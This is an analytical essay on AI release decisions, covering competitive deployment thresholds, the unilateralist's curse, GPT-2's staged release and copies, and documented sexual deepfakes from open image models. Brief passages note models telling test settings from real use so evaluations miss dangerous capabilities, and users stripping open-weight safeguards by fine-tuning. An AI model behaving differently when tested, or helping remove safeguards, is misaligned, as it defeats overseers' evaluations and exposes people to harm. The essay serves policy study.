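# How the least cautious AI developer sets the effective deployment threshold

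## What it means for the least cautious developer to set the threshold

Companies that build advanced AI systems mostly decide for themselves when a new system is safe enough to release. A developer's deployment threshold is the level of safety evidence and safeguards it requires before releasing a system. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts and checking who gets access. When only one company has a capability, its threshold determines whether the public gets it. Once several companies have it, the public gets it as soon as one of them is willing to release it. The effective threshold is the one that in practice determines whether a capability becomes available, whichever company releases it. When four conditions hold, it equals the lowest deployment threshold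 among the developers able to release a comparable system, meaning one that gives users roughly the same capability for the use in question.

A careful developer can spend a year on tests and filters that may protect the public only until a less careful rival catches up. In its voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Claude's developer Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused to build protections while others pressed on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In July 2026, the company added that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, which excuses it from promising to act alone.

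### Thresholds on paper and in conduct

Most written thresholds start from a list of dangerous capabilities, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. The developer may release a model below the listed level with ordinary care, but promises to add extra safeguards before releasing one above it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats such a capability threshold as a condition under which a risky activity may go ahead. OpenAI's policy, for example, rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

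Companies' published thresholds for deployment already differ. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation METR, covered twelve company policies. All twelve included safeguards for deployment, but only nine set conditions for halting a planned release; those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. Companies also used different tests for risk. OpenAI asked whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021, while Meta asked whether a particular model was necessary for a catastrophic scenario to occur. A model that only equalled one already on the market could therefore exceed OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's.

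The document also doesn't settle what a company will do when it has to decide whether to deploy a model. Companies lack clear methods for setting an acceptable level of risk, according to the second update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so their thresholds often become visible only when they restrict access to a model or delay its release. Either counts as withholding when the reason is safety.

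How a developer releases a system matters as much as when. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the provider can watch for misuse, cut off an account, fix a flaw for everybody at once or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the weights, anyone can download and run. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by further training, that the developer cannot make them install a fix, and that nobody can recall the copies. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which hinders casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere.

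Open-weight developers have tended to follow the leaders closely. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. This gap is a catch-up lag, the time between the first system with a capability and a comparable system from another developer.

### Three developers and a calendar

Three hypothetical developers, A, B and C, each build a system with the same worrying capability. Month 0 is when A's system is ready. A's threshold requires tests and safeguards that take a year to complete. B's requires a month of work, and C's requires nothing.

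| Developer | Ready | Waits | Releases | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 0 | 12 months | month 12 | hosted |
| B | month 2 | 1 month | month 3 | hosted |
| C | month 5 | none | month 5 | open weights |

The public can first use the capability at month 3, on B's servers, and anyone can download it from month 5. If a developer is ready at month *r* and waits *w* months to release, the public first gets access at the smallest value of *r* + *w* among the developers, here min(0 + 12, 2 + 1, 5 + 0) = 3.

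What did A's caution buy? Had A published its weights at month 0, the capability would have been public and beyond recall from that day. Measured against that, A's restraint bought three months with no public access at all and five months without a downloadable copy. It did not buy twelve. Measured against a hosted release at month 0, A bought only the three months, because C's weights would have appeared at month 5 in any case. (This takes for granted that B and C would be ready on the same dates whatever A did. An early release by A might help its rivals along, and then A's wait is worth somewhat more.)

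C is the least cautious of the three, but B's threshold determines the date of first access because C has nothing to release before month 5. A low threshold matters only once the developer that holds it can build the system. The effect of extra caution also depends on which developer exercises it. If A doubled its wait to two years, the public would notice no difference. If B waited four months, first access would move to month 5, when C's release would prevent any further delay. To delay first access the full twelve months, B would have to wait ten months and C seven.

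Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses, regardless of what else is available. Marginal risk is the additional risk from releasing it, given what is already available elsewhere. A's system is identical at month 0 and month 12, so its absolute risk is the same. Its marginal risk is large at month 0 but may be close to zero by month 12, even though A did nothing to reduce it.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and leave little evidence for estimating the total. But the measured marginal risk depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes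 the most dangerous models already available. Against the second baseline, every new model can look harmless while total risk climbs to a level that nobody would have accepted in one step.

### What the argument needs

Another developer's release makes A's caution irrelevant only to the extent that the systems are comparable, the harm does not depend on who released them, the release is hard to reverse, and nothing else stops it. Real cases meet these conditions to different degrees, and A's caution matters more wherever one fails.

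Comparing models' capabilities is harder than benchmark scores make it look. Companies struggle to judge even their own models. Williams and colleagues recall that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Judging a rival's model from published scores is harder still, since the tests may differ and the rival may present its results favorably. Suppose B's system can find simple software flaws and A's can find difficult ones. B's release at month 3 then makes the simple attacks available to everyone, but A's caution still protects the public from the difficult ones until another developer catches up.

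Whether it matters who released a system depends on the kind of harm. The argument that the least cautious developer sets the threshold is strongest for deliberate misuse, because a terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it. Williams and colleagues doubt that the argument holds completely even there. Malicious users may not know that a permissive model exists. They may find it awkward to switch, particularly from a hosted service to weights they must run themselves, and they may gain from using two models with different strengths. If A is well known and C is obscure, A's refusal still hinders some of these users.

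Accidents work differently. Bad medical advice, or a chatbot that feeds a user's delusions, does harm roughly in proportion to the number of people exposed. If A has a hundred million users and B a hundred thousand, B's careless release barely weakens A's reason to wait. The same is true of the danger that a system escapes its developer's control. Williams and colleagues suppose that one risky model carries a 1% chance of such an event; a second could then roughly double that chance, to 1.99% if the two are independent. For these harms, another developer's earlier release does little to justify releasing one's own model.

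Unlike C, B can withdraw its model if the release goes badly. If B closes its service at month 4, the public loses access to the capability until month 5, and A's caution matters again for that month. Closing the service does not undo what people have already done with the model, however. C cannot take its model back after uploading it, and anyone with the skill can remove its safeguards, so for those users the effective threshold may be even lower than C's. The harm can also grow after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a baseline comparison on release day does not settle how much harm a model can do downstream, partly because later fine-tuning can weaken its protections further.

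The argument also assumes that a developer willing to release a model is able to. Willingness is not enough in aviation, where Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. A law, a cloud provider that declines to host the model, large customers that refuse to buy it, or the courts could each hold an AI developer back. To illustrate liability, they give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to make him ill. Some legal systems would hold every mine liable, although no single mine's precautions would have saved him. Williams and colleagues do not claim to have settled how this reasoning would apply to AI companies. In the three-developer example, a law that stopped B from releasing but did not reach C would delay first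 access only from month 3 to month 5.

### Why one bar is lower than another

B waits one month where A waits twelve, perhaps because B has misjudged the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous capability before release. When many developers judge the same risk, the one with the most optimistic estimate releases first, even if all of them mean well. This effect is called the unilateralist's curse and has been modelled formally. The natural remedy is to share evidence, though it could also show that A was wrong.

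B may instead agree with A about the danger and accept it anyway, because most of the harm would fall on other people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an extreme case in which one state hurries, loses control of its AI and endangers every other state. Better evidence won't change B's decision, because B already believes the risk is there, but liability might.

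Tolerating more risk is not always selfish, however. C may believe that open weights do enough good to justify some danger. Bengio and colleagues note that open weights let researchers without large budgets study a model and find its flaws, let people adapt it to languages that big companies neglect, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. They say that for models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the people deciding will tolerate. For such a model, the lowest threshold is the right one, because A's year of waiting only delays the benefits to the public.

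Or B may share A's estimate and scruples but release early because it fears losing customers and investors to faster rivals. Writers on AI call this pressure on competing developers to cut safety work race dynamics, and theorists have modelled it as a game. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to itself when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was a collective action problem, in which the risk depends on every leading developer and a company that slows down falls behind. A developer in that position would gladly wait if it could be sure that the others would too, so an agreement can help it. An agreement helps much less if B has misjudged the danger or does not mind it.

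An outsider sees the same thing in every case, a short wait and an announcement that the system is safe.

### The direct effect and the indirect one

The direct effect of B's release at month 3 is that people can now use the capability, whatever A does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this point when it remarks that one company's strong security measures give limited protection if competitors deploy vulnerable systems. The release may also have an indirect effect if other developers lower their own bars in response. For example, A might see B's product on the market, judge that its own release would add little risk, and ship at month 3 too, nine months ahead of its plan.

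Williams and colleagues worry most about this second route. They argue that when companies measure risk against their competitors, the least responsible company in effect sets the baseline for the industry, and a single defector could quickly lead the others to lower their standards. Some companies' safety policies already permit this through a competitor clause, which makes a company's own requirements depend on what rivals do. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that companies could reasonably ask why they should spend time and money on protections that leave the world no safer. That objection has force for deliberate misuse when the systems are truly comparable, but very little for accidents, because A's hundred million users are now exposed as well as B's hundred thousand.

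The direct effect requires a rival to actually release a comparable system, but the indirect effect requires only a belief that one will. If A expects B to release at month 3, A may release at month 2 to be first, and the public then has the capability sooner than B alone would have provided it. If B's system turns out weaker than A feared, or B decides to wait, A will have created the availability it thought inevitable. A company that has cut its testing from twelve months to one may also keep the shorter testing for its next system, even if that system will have no rival for a year.

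## The unilateralist's curse and the release of GPT-2

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calculates how often the curse leads a well-meaning group to take a harmful step. None of its examples involve AI. In one, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV, and one of them mentions the discovery at a conference although most think publishing it is too risky. In another, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols, and one does so after the other nineteen decide against it. AI researchers faced their own case in 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld most of it.

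### Honest errors and the highest estimate

Suppose *N* actors can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous result. The step has a value to the world, *V*\*, which is the same whoever takes it and which nobody knows. Each actor's estimate equals *V*\* plus a random error, and the errors are independent with a mean of zero. Each actor takes the step if its estimate is above 0.

When *V*\* is negative, nobody should act, and an actor goes wrong only if its error is large enough to push its estimate above 0. Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. Then one actor goes wrong with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*\*). All *N* hold back with probability *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one acts is

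*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*.

If a step has a true value of −1 and actors estimate that value with independent, normally distributed errors of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each error has a 0.841 chance of staying below 1. A lone actor therefore takes the harmful step 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor takes it is 50% with about four actors, 58% (1 − 0.841⁵) with five, and 82% with ten. A more harmful step is less likely to be taken, but the risk still grows with the number of actors. At a true value of −2, a lone actor takes the step 2% of the time, and at least one of five actors takes it 11% of the time.

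None of the five is biased, and the average of their estimates will usually be close to the truth. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high, and more so as the group grows. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the object was worth, which economists call the winner's curse.

Bostrom and colleagues give some real cases. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 one of them, a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which probably only four governments knew. They published it because they thought nuclear secrecy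 did more damage than disclosure would. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too early to judge that case.

For five actors to bring the risk back to the lone actor's 16%, each must take the harmful step only 3.4% of the time, because the chance that none of them takes it is then 0.966⁵, or about 84%. They must therefore act only on an estimate above about +0.83. The group forgoes few good steps under this stricter bar. If the true value is +1, at least one of the five clears it 98% of the time, compared with 84% for a lone actor with a bar of 0.

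### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues use this to argue for a moral rule, the principle of conformity. Someone acting for the common good who could take or block a step alone should become less likely to do so, to the point where the group as a whole no longer acts too often or too seldom. They describe three ways of following the principle.

One remedy is for the actors to share their data and reasoning in the hope of resolving the disagreement. If five actors pooled their estimates and acted on the average, the standard deviation of the error would shrink from 1 to about 0.45, and they would take the harmful step roughly 1% of the time. This is often impossible because the actors may not know of one another. In the HIV example, the dispute is over whether to tell more people about the virus at all. People also continue to disagree after a full briefing.

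An actor that cannot talk to the others can still correct its own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues reason that its decision matters only if everyone else has declined, in which case it is the most optimistic member of the group and has probably overestimated. Sensible bidders at an auction likewise bid a little less than they think the object is worth. If the true values of possible steps are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the threshold for acting that maximises the expected result over all possible steps is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. The figure of +0.83 is instead the threshold that brings the group's risk back to that of a lone actor for one step known to be worth −1. To make the correction, an actor must guess how many others there are, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that people can seldom do it properly.

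The last way is for actors to keep their own opinions but change their conduct, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Any rule that gives the decision to one member of the group would work, even letting the tallest decide, but nobody would accept that rule. More plausibly, the actors could obey laws and customs that already discourage acting alone, or hold a majority vote. If they cannot communicate, each can act on how they think a vote would go. Molecular biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which settled guidelines for resuming. Obeying national law works less well for steps with worldwide effects, because the decision passes to whichever country is most willing to permit them.

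The rules differ a good deal in what they prevent and what they let through. For five actors with independent errors of standard deviation 1, the chances are these:

| Rule | Harmful step (−1) goes ahead | Good step (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One actor decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Any one may act, on an estimate above 0 | 58% | over 99% |
| Any one may act, on an estimate above +0.83 | 16% | 98% |
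| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All act on the average estimate | 1% | 99% |
| All must agree | under 1% | 42% |

The bottom row shows the reverse of the curse. When any one actor can veto a step, the actor with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and the group blocks more than half of the good steps. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the others support. An agreement between AI developers is one way to decide jointly, and its effect would depend heavily on whether it required a majority or everyone's consent.

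### Shared errors and private gains

Independent errors are the assumption that real developers are least likely to satisfy, because they read the same papers, run similar tests and hire from one another. If the correlation between any two estimates is 0.5, the chance that at least one of five developers takes the harmful step falls from 58% to 41%, and if all five always make the same error, it is 16%. Correlation lowers this risk but also makes the remedies less effective. Five developers whose tests all miss the same capability will confidently vote for release, and averaging their estimates does not remove the error they share. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledged that actual agents are likely to have different prior beliefs and overlapping information, and would need a far more complex model.

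Bostrom and colleagues deliberately left commercial motives out of their model to show that the problem arises without them. In a note to the 2013 version, they observe that selfish actors can go wrong because their interest may conflict with the common good or because they may overestimate what they will gain. To add such motives to the model, suppose each of five developers expects a private gain worth 0.5 on the same scale and counts it in full. Each then releases if its estimate of the system's value to the world is above −0.5. For a system worth −1 to the world, a lone developer now releases 31% of the time, and at least one of five does so 84% of the time. If the private gain is greater than 1, every developer would release the system even if it knew the true value exactly. The model also assumes that actors don't respond to one another, unlike models of race dynamics.

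The number of actors, *N*, is also harder to determine than it looks. It counts everyone able to release the model, and in AI that number tends to grow while the first developer waits. If a company delays release by a year to study the danger, the number of possible releasers may grow from two to ten. The chance that the model stays withheld therefore falls with time, even if nobody becomes less careful, though this is not an argument for publishing at once.

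### The objection from history

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay posted to the forum LessWrong, defends defying the majority, with Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov among its examples. It argues that loyalty, the wish to conform, and punishments ranging from lost promotions to execution already discourage people from acting alone, and that a general principle of conformity would discourage them further. The essay accepts that caution makes sense in fields such as weapons technology, but argues that people there already understand the dangers, and that anyone who wants to stop a release should say what specific harm it would do.

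Bostrom and colleagues had conceded much of this themselves. They admit that, judging by history, it is far from clear that following the principle would have made things better, because mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now recognise as progress. In the 2013 version they called it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. The 2016 paper keeps the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved.

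They have several replies. People may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. The vote could also include people who aren't able to act themselves, and many of them might have supported Ellsberg's leak. Or the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset an excessive respect for authority. If that respect persists, lifting the curse alone could make matters worse. The 2013 version adds that centuries of defiant science might amount to a single large bet on the benefits of knowledge, one that paid off by luck without having been wise.

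Readers who replied to the LessWrong essay found a different weakness in the examples: Galileo and the Church did not share a view of the common good, so their quarrel was not a case of people with the same aims estimating the same value. One reply added that a majority can be an illusion. If most people take their opinion from one guru, their agreement is about as much evidence as the guru's opinion alone. The advice that followed was to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which means forming independent judgements but consulting many people before doing anything important.

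Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the paper's argument and asks where it matters. He argues that institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch side effects. Entrepreneurs should back ideas that most people think worthless, since the market benefits from the few that succeed. Armstrong thinks the curse does harm where no such institution exists, and he names three settings: small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas, and new technologies. His example of poor regulation is leaded petrol, whose designer worked in the 1920s without a government able to catch dangerous products. He counts future AI in all three settings, but not the AI of 2016.

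Armstrong's test seems the most useful one for AI releases. The historical heroes mostly acted against institutions that could punish them, which created the opposing pressure that Bostrom and colleagues describe. An AI researcher who published a model in 2019 faced no such pressure, because publishing was normal and the laboratory that held back was the dissident.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 is a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and made it in four sizes, and the larger ones wrote more coherent text. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it cited worries about malicious uses and stated "we are not releasing the trained model" (ADTmag, *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). It published only the smallest version, fearing that people would use the larger ones to write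 fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019).

What followed was a staged release. OpenAI put out one size at a time, watched what people did with it, and used the findings to decide about the next. The intervals were also meant to give researchers time to work on defences and the public time to grow more sceptical of what it read. Outsiders were at work on copies all the while, so the calendar of 2019 has two kinds of entry:

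| Date in 2019 | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI | releases the version with 124 million parameters |
| May | OpenAI | releases 355 million, with sample outputs from all four sizes |
| 6 June | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich | announces a copy of the 1.5 billion version and plans to publish it |
| 13 June | Leahy | decides not to publish |
| August | OpenAI | releases 774 million |
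| between August and November | a group at Brown University | publishes a copy of the 1.5 billion version |
| 5 November | OpenAI | releases the 1.5 billion version |

OpenAI's motives were mixed. Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI staff, quotes a senior member under the name Cameron. He remembered sitting in an airport at the turn of the year, generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and being startled by how good it had become. People had earlier told him not to release the model before the US midterms in November 2018. But he also called the decision "a symbolic thing", because OpenAI expected publication habits to matter much more in five years and wanted to start changing them while the stakes were low, even if it looked like a joke.

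Fear of a rival also contributed. In January 2019 Google researchers wrote about a related system and listed generating long, realistic articles among its possible uses. Cameron and his colleagues expected Google to publish as usual and wanted to shape the discussion first. Shevlane explains that staged release only made sense if OpenAI was ahead, because otherwise the capability would already be widely available.

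Many researchers thought OpenAI's claim to be ahead was exaggerated. One critic mocked OpenAI on Twitter for treating GPT-2 as dangerous after a small improvement on a standard test. Another wrote that the work was mainstream and asked what withholding it could achieve. In what Shevlane calls the identification problem, a laboratory that withholds a model has to point to something both risky and new, but progress comes in small steps and every claim of novelty looks like a bid for credit. Shevlane still judges GPT-2 an unusually good candidate for withholding, because such coherent text was only then coming within reach of other groups.

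### One copy withheld, one published

Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich with no research funding. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) reports that he spent about 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and 600 to 800 euros on cloud services. Google provided the expensive specialised chips free through a research programme. He had already published a model slightly larger than the 355-million-parameter version, the largest GPT-2 model then available for anyone to download. On 6 June, by the dates on his posts, he promised to release the full-sized copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

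A week later he had changed his mind. Solaiman and colleagues attribute this to his discussions with other researchers, which makes it the episode's clearest example of the first remedy in the 2016 paper. With OpenAI's help he had also found that his copy was poor. On one common test of next-word prediction, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and his model 43.79, and the gap was wider on two others. In *Addendum* (2019) he doubted that his model was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest version. He still withheld it, writing that someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model and that publishing it would undermine what he had come to believe. His restraint shows that persuasion can work, but it protected the public from very little because his model was not comparable to GPT-2.

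The copy from Brown was better. Two master's students who had never worked on language models, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained it with two colleagues and reported scores similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided. *OpenGPT-2* gives two reasons for publishing the weights. The first is that GPT-2 was so easy to copy that a great many people could do it, so OpenAI had delayed its release on the false assumption that copying was hard. The second is that the best tools for detecting machine-written text were large language models, so defenders needed access to one. The team had tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators about technical details, without success.

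When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had copied GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. Hugging Face and the makers of Grover had kept their largest models to themselves, and AI21 Labs had published only a small one. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible", but complained that it was often unclear whom to contact at other organisations or how to talk frankly about unpublished work.

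### What OpenAI found, and when it let go

OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019). In its announcement, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, documentation or cases of misuse.

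The evidence came mainly from monitoring public forums and sites where disinformation campaigns and hate groups organise. Solaiman and colleagues found that talk of misuse had declined by mid-May, and that those who had discussed it understood little of the technology. They attributed the interest to press coverage. They acknowledged that this method would miss skilled criminals and states, who do not plan in public. They added that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

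Tests with outside partners were less comforting. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist texts from four ideologies, and the resulting models could write propaganda for each. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time, which the company thought too unreliable to use alone. At Cornell University, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's articles out of ten, giving 6.07 to the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 to the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 to the largest. OpenAI took the small final increase in credibility as a reason to release the largest version, which meant measuring its marginal risk against a model the company had published three months earlier.

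The Brown group's copy of GPT-2 and other copies probably made it pointless for OpenAI to depart from its release schedule but had little effect on when it published the last version. OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan to give the field an example of a complete staged release, even though larger language models had appeared since August. In August it had already expected to publish the last version within a few months. Solaiman and colleagues also wrote that secrecy no longer worked as a strategy because motivated people could copy the results. The copies did shorten the time the capability stayed out of public reach, which was between six and nine months and ended when the Brown group published.

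### Does the curse explain it?

The release of GPT-2 fits the unilateralist's curse in outline, but two of the assumptions behind the curse don't hold. Several groups could have published, most refrained, and one that saw more benefit in publishing went ahead.

Gokaslan and colleagues argued for publication largely on the grounds that other people could copy GPT-2 anyway, so one more copy would do little harm. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, an action has one fixed value and no actor's estimate depends on what the others will do. Reasoning from what others are expected to do can lead everyone to publish, even if they would all have preferred that nobody did. The Brown release is therefore a better example of a belief about rivals lowering the threshold for release than of random error.

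The refusals are also hard to interpret, partly because the groups did not judge independently. OpenAI had told the whole field that it was worried, and then talked to the groups one by one. If they had judged independently and publication had been clearly good, with a value of +1, each group should have published 84% of the time, and so many refusals would suggest that most of them thought it harmful. Some systems were also proprietary, and a company may withhold a model for reasons unrelated to the public good.

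The curse does harm only when *V*\* is negative, and nobody demonstrated any harm from the Brown copy. Its publication doesn't settle the sign of *V*\*. Suppose an observer thinks publishing is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. At least one of five independent actors would almost certainly publish in the first case and would do so 58% of the time in the second, so seeing the model appear should raise the observer's confidence that publishing was good only from 50% to 63%.

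### Was the caution misplaced?

From the start, many academic researchers found OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt (Fortune, 2025). The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued that suppressing access is appropriate only for certain kinds of dangerous technology, and that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and bad for research. The Gradient also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which challenged the near-universal belief that access to AI is good in itself.

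The argument resurfaced in 2025, when OpenAI described its caution over GPT-2 as disproportionate to the system's apparent power. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who helped write the 2019 report, accused the company of rewriting its history. He maintained that GPT-2 had deserved the caution, and that releasing it in stages was consistent with OpenAI's current practice of learning from each deployment.

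The absence of visible misuse supports the critics up to a point. It suggests that low-skilled users were unlikely to have been waiting to flood the internet with GPT-2's text, and Solaiman and colleagues accepted that such threats were less immediate than they had thought. But it does not show that the worry was unreasonable in February, when nobody had run the tests, and it does not cover the skilled users whom OpenAI could not observe. The delay also did only modest harm, since researchers had a smaller version from the first day and the full model after nine months. The stronger complaint is about the reason OpenAI gave. Its own staff said that part of the purpose was to practise a new habit, and a laboratory that warns of danger partly for practice should expect people to be less likely to believe its next warning.

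Staged release did spread. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release (2023)* describes it as a method that some researchers still recommended four years later, and estimates that serious study of a model's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. OpenAI could not choose how long it would have. Five years after the decision, Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, compared it to trading on a financial market, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that by then anyone could train a model of that class from scratch for around $20. The Brown students' version had cost $50,000.

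## Sexual deepfakes from Stable Diffusion to Grok

Nobody could show that the published copy of GPT-2 had hurt anyone, but the harm from image generators, programs that make a picture from a written description, is better documented. People have used them to make sexual images of children and of real women who had not consented, and charities, newspapers and researchers have counted some of the results. Much of the documented harm involves two releases. In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of its model Stable Diffusion. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave users of the social network X a tool for editing other people's photographs with its chatbot, Grok.

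### DALL-E 2 and its open rival

OpenAI had a strong image generator first but limited who could use it. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that 200 artists, researchers and trusted users got access to DALL-E 2 in March 2022, and that the company admitted 1,000 people a week from April. On 20 July it began inviting a million more from its waiting list, according to *DALL·E now available in beta* (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 on its own servers, with filters that rejected sexual and violent requests.

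Stability AI moved much faster. In mid-August it gave Stable Diffusion to just over a thousand researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) described the model as similar in function to DALL-E 2 but without its filters against depicting public figures. On 22 August the company released the code and weights publicly, and the model ran on most recent consumer hardware, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022). The public version came with a safety filter that anyone running the model at home could switch off. The licence prohibited harmful uses, but Stability AI could not see whether people obeyed it.

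A comparable system became available to download about five months after OpenAI's first preview. On 28 September, 37 days after Stability AI published the weights, OpenAI dropped its waiting list.

Stable Diffusion, a free rival with no waitlist, may not have forced OpenAI to open DALL-E 2 to everyone. OpenAI had been widening access since April, and the largest step, inviting a million people, came a month before Stable Diffusion's weights were released. By late September more than 1.5 million people were already using DALL-E, so ending the waitlist changed less than the announcement suggests. OpenAI (2022) instead explained that months of real use had let it strengthen its filters and build new ways to detect misuse. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) likewise reported that the slow opening had been a response to safety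 concerns.

A company under competitive pressure would probably give the same explanation, so the statement is weak evidence. At most, the record suggests that Stable Diffusion brought the last step forward by some weeks. It does not show that OpenAI lowered its standards for what the model would draw, and OpenAI claimed to have raised them. The indirect effect, in which one release leads a rival to relax its standards, is hard to find here.

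Anyone whose request DALL-E 2 blocked could now download a model that would generate the image. On 22 August, Stability AI's threshold became the effective one for sexual images of real people, and OpenAI's better filters could no longer change that.

The release also did a lot of good. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, stressed that Stability AI had "released the whole thing", so people could run the model on their own machines and use it commercially. Artists and programmers did not have to wait for an invitation. Most of them had no interest in making nude images of anyone, and a ban on open image models would have taken the tool from them too. But the release harmed the people shown in the sexual images, who had no say in it.

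### What analysts counted

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it taken down. For *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), it counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark web forum in a single month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that were not clearly legal. They judged 2,562 realistic enough for British law to treat them like photographs of abuse, and another 416 criminal under a law on drawings and other non-photographic images. Together, these made up about 15% of the images posted.

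The foundation found that offenders made the images with openly downloadable software, above all Stable Diffusion. They could get everything they needed legally and then work offline, where no company could detect them. The study shows that by 2023 offenders were producing such images in quantity with tools that no provider could withdraw. It covered a forum chosen because offenders used it, so it cannot show how common the practice is elsewhere.

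*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford, measured the supply of deepfake tools. It searched the descriptions of models on two large sharing sites for variants adapted to reproduce one identifiable person. Such a variant can be a LoRA, a small add-on file trained on as few as 20 photographs and attached to a general model such as Stable Diffusion.

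They found nearly 35,000 of these variants, which people had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of them, ranging from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the descriptions indicated a sexual purpose. The download count doesn't show how many images people made, and some of the variants surely produced only ordinary portraits. The count also leaves out files that people shared privately.

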